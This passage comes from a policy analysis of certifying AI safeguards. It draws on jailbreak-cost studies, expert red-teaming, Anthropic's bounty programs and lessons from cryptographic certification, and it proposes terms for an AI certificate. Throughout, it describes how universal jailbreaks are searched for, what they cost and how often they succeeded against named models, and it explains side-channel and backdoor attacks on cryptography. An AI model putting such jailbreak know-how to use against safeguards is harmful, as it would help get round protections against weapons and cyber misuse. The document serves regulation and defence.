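Expertise greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. Random search took about 16 combinations per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and about 56 on Gemini. With the expert's combinations, it took 1.3 and 2.2. The dollar figures for random search therefore probably overstate a skilled attacker's fees, though they also leave out the attacker's wages.

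The automated grading probably missed some jailbreaks. In a comparison with human verdicts on 600 answers, the graders wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

In biology, the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. This makes the high cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology less convincing. But the same test found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the graders can detect such jailbreaks. Both companies' services also blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model could answer, which suggests that their defenses are stronger in biology.

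### Calculating the price

In one of their two cost calculations, Timm and colleagues divided the money they spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which gave averages of $58 and $278. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 in total.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak. The estimates for separate subjects assume somebody who goes through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, discards those that work on fewer than four, and tests the rest more thoroughly. The search ends with the first combination that passes the second test. Its expected cost is

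price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor.

The second test brings the number of attempts on a combination to 103. That is enough to give at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one with a rate of 85%:

[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6.

If a share s of combinations passes the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95s attempts per combination. The attacker tries n/W combinations, where n is the number on the list and W is the number expected to pass both tests. Timm and colleagues give less weight to combinations with middling success rates when calculating W.

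Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, 100 of 1,000 combinations pass the first test, 20 pass both, and the duplication factor is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 1,000/20 = 50 combinations, so the estimate is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66. Without the first test, every combination would take 103 attempts and the estimate would be about $386.

The duplication factor raises the price when the successful jailbreaks share many techniques, because ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. This is reasonable for measuring exposure but harder to defend for measuring spending, because someone who tries a fixed list in random order will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones.

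When no combination works, W is zero and the estimated cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for failure rates. With 1,000 combinations, the attacker would have to try more than 333 on average. This lower limit is an average for random search, so a lucky attacker could need far fewer tries. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one in the first 35 tries.

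The published limit of $14,200 deserves some caution. For a model on which almost nothing passes the first test, an attacker who uses that test makes about 8 attempts per combination, and one who skips it makes 103. The formula should give these attackers limits that differ by a factor of about 13, but Timm and colleagues report $14,200 for both. They also report the same figure for every model and subject without a success, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. They don't publish those prices, so outsiders can't recalculate the limit.

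If $14,200 is the right limit for an attacker who skips the first test, the limit for one who doesn't would be about $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still cost more to break than Grok 4.5 and Gemini, but the data would no longer show that they cost over a hundred times as much. The jailbreak counts, 63 and 18 compared with none, don't depend on this calculation and are better evidence of the difference.

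Prices also depend on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24, apparently the simple average, while the estimate in the table is $206. When Timm and colleagues changed the settings of the first test, Grok's median cost across the five subjects ranged from $120 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300. The order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual prices.

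### A minimum standard that leaves out adaptive attacks

FAR.AI used the same jailbreak techniques to write its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defenses so that no known or easily discovered version of them reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several companies already use such defenses in their products and have described them publicly. A model that falls short has weaknesses its developer could have prevented with existing methods.

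The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic. They acknowledge that these can work especially well against the strongest models, where static attacks stop making progress. But each adaptive attack requires its own search against the live model. That would have been feasible for a handful of prompts, but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests on several models, so they postponed adaptive attacks to a later version.

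That is a sensible choice for a minimum standard, but a regulator shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that experts would fail. For example, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, although AISI had earlier developed one in six hours. The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI had updated its safeguards between the two tests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when buying AI systems, or use the results to decide which models need closer testing. The second use seems safer, because if contracts depended on a fixed list of techniques, developers would train their models against that list and a pass would gradually become less informative. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defenses change.

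### Risk-compute curves

A single price also hides how quickly an attacker's chances improve with more effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues show this with a risk-compute curve. In one experiment, they let each attack take up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests and calculated two numbers as the limit rose:

- Risk is the share of requests that the attack has broken within that number of steps.
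- Computational pressure is the average number of operations spent per request. An attack stops adding operations to a request once it succeeds.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens. The curve plots risk against pressure. The compute to 50% risk is the pressure at which an attack has succeeded on half the requests, or infinity if it never does. A second measure, average efficiency, is based on the area under the curve and indicates how much risk the attacker gains for the compute used.

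The table gives the results for one open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, in trillions of operations | Average efficiency, in thousandths of risk per trillion operations | Requests broken within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 22.8 | 23.0 | 94% |
| Rewriting by another model | 38.9 | 13.6 | 97% |
| Search using the model's internals | 399.7 | 1.3 | 73% |

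Rewriting is the strongest attack if judged only by the last column. But templates needed about 40% less compute than rewriting to succeed on half the requests, so an attacker with little compute would start with templates.

The attack that needs the least compute also gives the best indication of whether a defense is helping. Breaking Qwen2.5-7B took 20 times as much compute as breaking the smallest model in its family when the attack used the model's internals, but only 2.8 times as much when it used templates. In another comparison, safety training raised the compute that templates needed to reach 50% risk by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. It also made the model more vulnerable to the search using its internals, which had never broken half the requests before the training.

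The absolute numbers need checking because they seem to leave out much of the judging, and adding it would narrow the gaps between attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues include in their count the work of a judge, a model with 8 billion weights that reads at least 1,800 tokens per verdict on average. By their formula, one verdict takes about 29 trillion operations, more than the table's whole total for templates. The experiments also covered only small open models, so the results may not apply to a commercial system with several layers of safeguards.

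### What a successful or failed attack shows

If a team breaks a system for $1,000, the cheapest attack on that system costs at most $1,000. This remains true for that version of the system, and later discoveries can only lower the limit. If a team spends $1,000 and fails, it has learned only that its method didn't work with that budget, and another method might succeed for $50.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, or about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before additional safeguards and on none afterward. FAR.AI's static search also found no universal jailbreak. Yet AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

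At $200 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time costs $1,600. AISI had inside information and tested the system while it was still changing, so this isn't the price an ordinary attacker would have paid to break the final product. But it shows that the amount spent on failed attacks can be a very poor guide to the price of a successful one.

A regulator should therefore report the cost of a successful attack as an upper limit on the cost of breaking the model, and always name the method behind any lower limit. For example, it should write "random combinations of these 67 techniques would cost at least $14,000 on average" rather than only "at least $14,000", which is misleading alone. Others can check the full claim once FAR.AI publishes the missing prices.

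### What the next attacker pays

Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to pay for the search. If they share it, the next attacker can copy it for almost nothing. A search that cost $14,000 works out at $14 per user if a thousand people use the jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to become less effective because developers can fix published jailbreaks. However, 0DIN, a security company that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that 11 old jailbreaks from its catalog still worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.7. The company sells security testing, so it benefits from publicizing such results. It had to stop testing when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum. The decline is encouraging, but a customer who already had one of the 11 did not need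 to search for a jailbreak.

Automation also reduces the human effort needed to find new jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attacks like this replace some of an expert's hours with computing, so less skilled people can repeat them more easily.

Better attack programs also achieve more with each hour of computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing, less than a third of the figure for GPT-5.6. But this figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, and OpenAI says its newer attack programs achieve more with the same amount. A regulator therefore can't tell from these two figures which model had the harder test.

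### Fixing a budget and testing again

An audit's budget should limit several resources at once, for example 200 expert hours, $20,000 of computing and 100,000 queries. If it limited only expert hours, a team could replace people with an enormous automated search, and the result would no longer describe the kind of attacker the regulator had in mind. Smart card evaluators have a similar problem and combine several kinds of effort into one rating.

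Testers should record when each successful attack occurs, not only whether any attack succeeds. OpenAI does something similar for GPT-6 Astra, reporting how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attempts increases.

Suppose five teams each have 40 hours. Three break the system, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two run out of time. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the estimated average time to a break is the total time worked divided by the number of breaks:

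(6 + 15 + 31 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 44 hours.

Averaging only the three successes would give about 17 hours and ignore the 80 hours that the other two teams spent without success. The assumption of a constant chance of success is doubtful, because teams learn as they work and some are better than others. The regulator should therefore also publish the shortest time, six hours, which doesn't depend on that assumption and sets an upper limit on how long the fastest attack takes.

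Tests need repeating whenever the developer changes the safeguards, and at fixed intervals, such as every three months, because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. A new version can be harder to break in one subject but not in others. Using its expert combinations, FAR.AI found ten universal biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects it found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

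To find out why the cost of breaking a model has changed, the regulator can keep the old attacks and, if the developer agrees, the old system. Running the old attacks on the new system shows whether earlier fixes still work. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and found no significant loss of protection against the known jailbreaks it tested. Running the new attacks on the old system shows how much attackers have improved.

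The regulator can then allow for attacks becoming faster between tests. If the time needed to break a system halves every six months, a system must withstand 800 hours of attack at the start of the year to still withstand 200 hours at the end. The six-month figure is only an example, and the regulator could replace it with a measured one after a few years of repeated tests.

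## Certifying against improving attacks, as cryptography does

A certificate based on 200 hours of attack goes out of date as attackers get faster. Governments have faced this problem for decades with cryptographic products, such as encryption software and the chips in bank cards. They use two main kinds of certification. In one, laboratories check that a product follows a specification. In the other, they estimate how strong an attacker it can resist.

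### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that creates secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Laboratories test modules for the US and Canadian governments against the FIPS 140-3 standard, which NIST adapted from two international standards. Vendors need a certificate to sell to US agencies, because the US government treats data encrypted by an untested module as unprotected, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

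The laboratory first checks that the module carries out approved algorithms correctly. It gives the module keys and messages whose correct outputs are already known. Every bit has to match, so nobody has to judge whether an output is good enough. For example, when the key is 00 01 02 … 0f, the standard cipher AES must turn the block 00 11 22 … ff into 69 c4 e0 … 5a. The test covers only a sample of inputs, so it can miss rare bugs. A module that gets one input in four billion wrong would pass 10,000 random tests more than 99.999% of the time.

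The laboratory then checks how well the module protects its keys. The vendor chooses one of four levels:

1. Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special physical protection.
2. Seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the module.
3. Stronger barriers, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens the module.
4. Protection on every side, including against abnormal voltage and temperature.

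According to Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-3 also added tests at the higher levels for attacks that read secrets from outside the module without opening it. The earlier standard, FIPS 140-2, did not require these tests.

The certificate does not establish that the approved algorithms are hard to break. NIST judges that separately when it approves them.

### Queues and expiry dates

The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which sends its results to a program run jointly by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers send comments and questions back to the laboratory. The process can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*.

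In June 2026, laboratories were testing 233 modules, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). Another 181 had reached the government stage by November 30, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives the status of 172 of them. Reviewers were working on 69, and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, nine of them for less than five weeks. This is much shorter than the wait of nearly two years that ABI Research described.

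The program cut its backlog partly by lowering its standards. It began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 review in 2022, but only 19 had passed by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The program then offered interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These certificates last two years instead of the usual five, according to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*.

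Certificates also expire when a standard does. Under NIST's schedule, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list after September 21, 2026. Agencies can keep using these modules in existing systems, but vendors can no longer use the certificates to support new federal sales (Gervis, 2025, *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*). This gives vendors a reason to meet the newer standard even if nobody has broken their products, so the government doesn't have to find a fault in each old module.

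A certificate also covers only the version the laboratory tested. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* advises buyers to match the certificate to the exact software or firmware they run, not just to the product family.

### Rating an attack with points

Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products, deals with attackers more directly. Laboratories search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. This vulnerability analysis has five levels, and at the highest, AVA_VAN.5, a product must resist attackers with "high" attack potential.

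Evaluators of smart cards and similar chips measure attack potential with the point system in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They score the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of devices and equipment that an attack needs. Each factor is scored once for finding the attack and again for repeating it on another device, assuming the second attacker has the first one's instructions. Evaluators may add points for special test devices, but only for finding the attack. They base the result on the easiest attack, because a real attacker would choose it. A total of 16 to 20 points means the product resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high.

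*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on security chips made by Infineon. The chips' timing during one step of making a digital signature depended on a secret number, and a probe held near the chip could pick up the difference. An attacker who had a few minutes with a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in, could then calculate its secret key and make a copy. The calculation took about 24 hours, and the equipment cost about €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*.

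The table applies ENISA's points to EUCLEAK. Several entries are judgment calls.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | More than a month to find, just over a day to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert to invent it, a trained person to follow instructions |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 | No confidential documents |
| Devices needed | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten |
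| Equipment | 3 | 4 | A specialized measuring setup |
| Test devices | 2 | – | A similar card was on sale, but nobody knew it could serve this purpose |
| Total | 15 | 10 | |

The total of 25 falls in the moderate range. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, calls reproducing EUCLEAK "particularly crafty", so repeating the attack may deserve an expert's 4 points, which would raise the total to 27. Counting several kinds of expert for finding it would raise the total to 29. Scoring the equipment as ordinary, the repeat time as under a day and the test card as freely available would lower the total to 18. All these scores are below 31, so chips certified at the highest level apparently did not meet that level's requirement.

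The same attack will also score fewer points in future, because ENISA stops giving points for developing a new type of attack after a date that the certification body sets. If an evaluator with ordinary training could adapt EUCLEAK to another chip in less than a week, and everyone knew about the test card, the points for finding the attack would fall from 15 to 7. The total would fall to 17, only just enough for a basic rating.

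### How certified products failed

Infineon's chips passed about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis in the 14 years before Roche found the flaw. There were also nearly 30 reviews to maintain existing certificates, according to a passage from Roche's paper quoted under *YubiKey side channel attack* (2024), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog.

The number of evaluations was misleading because they were not independent. If each of the 80 had independently had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would have been about 98% (1 − 0.95⁸⁰). ENISA's rules let a laboratory that tests a card rely on an earlier evaluation of its chip, which saves work but can repeat an oversight. Evaluators had good reason to look for timing and electromagnetic leaks, since ENISA's standard attacks exploit them, but they had not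 found the leak in this calculation. As far as Roche knows, nobody had publicly demonstrated such an attack on this version of the algorithm before.

SC Media reports that Roche began disclosing the flaw on April 19, 2024, and that Infineon had tested a patch to its library by July 26. The patch did not help YubiKeys already sold, since their owners can't update the firmware. Roche still advised people to keep using them, because they protect against fake login pages and an attacker needs physical access to exploit the flaw.

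Another Infineon flaw, ROCA, had affected far more people in 2017. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can forge signatures. To generate keys faster, Infineon's software chose primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is a product of many small primes, and k and a vary from key to key. These numbers really were prime, and the keys signed and verified messages correctly, so known-answer tests would find nothing wrong. But the pattern gave attackers a shortcut. Researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic estimated that a 2048-bit key would take at most about 100 years of work on one processor core. With 1,000 cores, that is about five weeks. Certification had not established that the primes were unpredictable enough.

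About 750,000 Estonian identity cards used the faulty software. Estonians use these cards to sign contracts and vote online, so a forged signature could do serious harm. The government suspended the affected cards' digital certificates in November 2017 and had holders update their cards, often over the internet. The updated cards used elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography that the chips already supported. Without that alternative, Estonia would have had to replace the cards.

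With Dual_EC_DRBG, the standard itself was at fault. NIST published this method for generating random numbers in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. From a secret number s, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes its next secret. Suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can work out sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying by d then gives

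d × sQ = s × dQ = sP,

which reveals the next secret and all later output.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built in such a back door. NIST advised against using the method that year and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. A module could pass its tests by using the suspect points exactly as published, because the laboratory checked that the module followed the standard and did not check the standard itself for a back door.

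### How cryptographers plan for better attacks

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits. If the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, the algorithm has n bits of security, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. NIST's current minimum is 112 bits, roughly the strength of RSA with a 2048-bit key against the best published attacks.

The records for factoring RSA numbers show how large a margin this leaves. The public record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). A key of that length has about 74 bits of security, according to *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, Weis factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The calculation would have taken one graphics processor (GPU) about 30 years, but it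 took ten days spread across many machines (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

For the best published method, the work needed to factor a large number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit number, and a 2048-bit number about 35 billion times as hard. If factoring RSA-896 took 30 GPU-years, a 1024-bit key would take about 900 and a 2048-bit key about a trillion. These figures are rough, because the formula leaves out memory and other practical limits. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents have since made attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper, but that 2048-bit keys remained secure against the agents.

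Security estimates in bits assume that nobody finds a much better attack. That assumption failed for SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2022 it advanced to the fourth round of NIST's public competition for new standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven used a mathematical theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. That version was supposed to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, but the attack took only roughly 10¹³ operations, or 43 bits.

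The competition still worked, because it exposed SIKE to attack before governments relied on it. Similarly, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that an Anthropic model took about 60 hours to find a much better attack on HAWK, a signature method in a later NIST process. No production system used HAWK.

The same research improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling. The full 128-bit version has ten rounds, and the extra three give cryptographers time to react. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither finding affects production systems.

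According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, other people can easily check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK to see whether it recovers keys. The AES speedup is harder to check, because even a computer-checked proof depends on people having stated the theorem correctly. A regulator who withdraws certificates because of new attacks will have the same difficulty checking reports that nobody can quickly reproduce.

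Retirement dates let users replace an algorithm before it fails. NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, according to *Is RSA broken?*. But an algorithm can fail before its retirement date. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, they are as old as the methods themselves. They do not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

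The companies didn't name the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

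A module that correctly runs an affected algorithm still meets its certificate's requirement, but the certificate is now less useful. These discoveries did not follow a published trend, unlike the RSA records, which came from better engineering of a known method. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of readiness is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, which also helped Estonia.

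### What transfers to AI models

Certifying named versions transfers well from cryptography, provided that "version" covers everything that affects the system's behavior. A developer can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, each classifier and the model's standing instructions, and the regulator can record these hashes on the certificate. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. For a hosted system, hashes don't prove that the developer is serving the same files to customers, so the regulator still needs inspections and ordinary test accounts.

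A regulator could also rate AI systems by the attackers they withstand, as smart card certifiers do, but it would need a different scale. AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. On ENISA's smart card scale, finding it would earn 1 point for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for ordinary equipment. Repeating it from instructions would probably earn only 2 more, for a computer. The total is 9, or 13 if the testers used sensitive inside knowledge, and both fall short of the 16 needed for the lowest rating. A scale for AI would need finer steps at the bottom to distinguish a system that withstands attack for an hour from one that does so for a week. It could also count the accounts the developer suspends instead of the devices an attack destroys.

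The distinction between finding an attack and repeating it is especially useful for AI. Once someone has extracted a master key that works on every card, ENISA generally gives no points for repeating the attack. A published universal jailbreak is close to such a key until the developer blocks it.

The rating should therefore include how quickly the developer fixes flaws. In ENISA's example, an attack that takes a week is impractical against a lost card if the issuer cancels its keys within days. Similarly, a jailbreak is less dangerous if the developer reliably blocks it within a day of publication.

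Expiry transfers too, but five years is far too long for an AI certificate. A better term would depend on how far the system exceeded its requirement. If the time needed to break a system halves every h months, a system that just withstands a test of T hours would withstand the certified C hours for another

h × log₂(T / C) months.

With h = 6, a test of 400 hours and a certificate for 200 hours, the term would be six months. If testers spend only the 200 certified hours, the formula gives a term of zero, because the certificate could be out of date the next day. The result depends on how accurately h is measured and does not allow for sudden discoveries, so the regulator also needs a way to withdraw certificates early.

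Withdrawing a certificate works well for hosted models, because the developer can change or stop the service for everyone, but less well once copies are outside the developer's control. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and no new standard will protect those copies. Similarly, people can keep using published model weights after a regulator withdraws the certificate.

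### What does not transfer

Known-answer tests are possible in cryptography because a cipher's specification gives one right output for each key and message. Harm from AI has no exact definition, so a regulator can write an equally exact specification only for narrow limits, such as the number of emails an agent may send.

AI safeguards also have no equivalent of key length. The factoring formula implies that doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits makes the best published attack about a billion times harder, while the key's owner needs only about eight times as much computing to sign a message. Developers can make a classifier stricter, but it will then block more innocent requests, and nobody can calculate in advance how many extra hours an attacker will need. Certifiers of AI safeguards can therefore report the effort that testers measured, but they can't extrapolate from it to claim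 that an attack would take a million years. Even cryptographers can make such calculations only for the attack methods they know, as the joint statement illustrates.

How quickly AI systems change is another obstacle. Five modules for Ubuntu 22.04, an operating system released in April 2022, were still going through NIST's program in November 2026. Some may be updates to already certified modules, but an AI system would still have changed many times during such a wait. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in the same month it released the model. An AI regulator needs to decide within weeks and have rules for changes made while a certificate is in force.

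Regulators could only partly copy cryptography's public competitions. Cryptographers publish a proposed algorithm and attack it for years before governments rely on it. AI companies usually release a model within months of training it, and most large-scale public testing starts at release. A regulator could ask developers to publish the design of a new safeguard early, but attackers would learn from it too. That risk is more serious for AI because a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key, which protects the cipher even when everyone knows the design.

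### Draft terms for an AI certificate

The terms below cover a hosted AI system certified against attackers with 200 expert hours and stated limits on money, computing and queries. The other time limits are starting points, and a regulator should adjust them as it gains experience.

1. **Coverage.** The certificate names the harm, the attackers' budget, the form of access, and the version of the weights and every safeguard. It also lists important kinds of attack that the testers did not try, so that buyers do not mistake an untested area for a safe one.

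2. **Term.** The certificate lasts six months if the testers' budget was at least twice the certified one, and three months otherwise. The three-month certificate carries a visible note that the system has no proven margin. Once the regulator has measured how quickly attacks improve, it replaces these periods with the formula above.

3. **Renewal.** Testers repeat the old attacks and then spend a full new budget on adaptive ones. At least one team must be new to the system and must not see the earlier teams' conclusions until it has finished. This reduces the risk that every evaluation repeats the same oversight, as happened with EUCLEAK.

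4. **Changes.** The developer reports any change to the weights, safeguards, tools or customer access before releasing it. New weights need a new certificate. For other changes, testers have 14 days to repeat the old attacks and spend 40 expert hours looking for new ones. An urgent security fix can go live at once, but the tests must follow.

5. **Suspension.** The regulator suspends the certificate within three days of confirming an attack that fits the certified budget. For a published attack, it counts the cost of copying the attack, not of inventing it. A jailbreak that took 1,000 hours to find can therefore lead to suspension once anyone can use it in ten minutes. If the developer has already blocked it everywhere, the regulator can keep the certificate in force while it tests the fix.

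6. **Reinstatement.** The developer has 30 days to fix the problem and pass a new adaptive test. Blocking only the reported prompt is not enough. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator withdraws the certificate.

7. **Immediate withdrawal.** The regulator withdraws the certificate at once if the developer hid a known failure, served customers a different system from the one tested, or lost control of the weights. In the last case the attackers may no longer face any safeguards, so the certified claim no longer describes their access.

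8. **Shared parts.** A public register lists the base model and safeguards that each certified product uses. When testers confirm a flaw in one of these parts, the regulator reviews every product that contains it. It does not wait for someone to break each one separately.

9. **Faulty tests.** If the test method turns out to be unsound, the regulator marks every certificate that depended on it as historical and sets a date for retesting. It publishes who proposed each requirement and why, so that outsiders can look for the kind of problem that affected Dual_EC_DRBG.

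10. **Existing customers.** Nobody may use an expired, suspended or withdrawn certificate to support a new sale. After an ordinary expiry, existing customers may continue for 90 days if they record how they are managing the risk. After a suspension or withdrawal, the regulator decides which uses must stop at once, based on the possible harm.

11. **Delays.** If the regulator cannot finish a renewal on time, it may extend the certificate once, for 30 days, and must mark the extension on the register. It may not shorten the test to clear a backlog. Developers pay fees that cover enough testers to meet the deadlines.

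These terms would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can suspend downloaded copies. The regulator should certify such a model before release, based on what it can do without safeguards. It should describe any later withdrawal of the certificate as a warning to users, since withdrawal would not stop them from using the model.

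## Using bug bounties as evidence

When a certificate lasts six months, a bug bounty can keep people attacking the system in the long gap between official tests. It also attracts people whom no auditor would have thought to hire. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 people attacked one system and four of them got through every level. An auditor who had picked six of the 339 at random would have had about a 7% chance of including any of those four. Auditors choose testers more carefully than that, but it is hard to predict which unusual approach will work.

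If nobody claims a bounty, the system may be strong, or people may not have tried very hard to break it. A bounty can support a budget claim only if the organizer records how many people took part, how long they worked and what they tried. Anthropic recorded much of this when it tested Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

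### Anthropic's private program

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which Anthropic ran with the bounty company HackerOne. From 800 applications, Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly based on how a language model scored their application answers for effort, skill and ethics. Participants tried to get the system to answer ten forbidden questions. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it answered.

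An automated grader compared each answer with a list of key facts drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once.

Sharma and colleagues counted 183 people as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. To estimate the hours worked, they divided the usage logs into short intervals and counted those in which a participant sent a query. They chose the interval length to fit the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate could be too high, since participants may have overstated their hours.

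None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. No report answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model did.

This result was good, but the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it. The grading was also weak. Many of the best reports scored points with long or vague answers that would have been little use to an attacker. An answer needed only half the full detail to earn payment, so participants had little reason to look for anything better.

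One report seemed to answer everything. A software error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report as a fault in the deployment, not in the classifier. That makes sense in a paper about classifiers, but a regulator should count such reports, because an attacker can use a fault in any part of the product.

### The public challenge

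Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work by participants. No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak. It called another winner's jailbreak borderline, because that winner had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the jailbreak considerably for some other questions. The remaining two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

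Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned almost at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and blocked new attacks. On the other hand, Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day.

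The two trials had different participants, questions and rules, so both results can be right. But if a regulator had certified the design after the private program because thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, it would have had to explain why one was found soon afterward.

### How many questions make a jailbreak universal?

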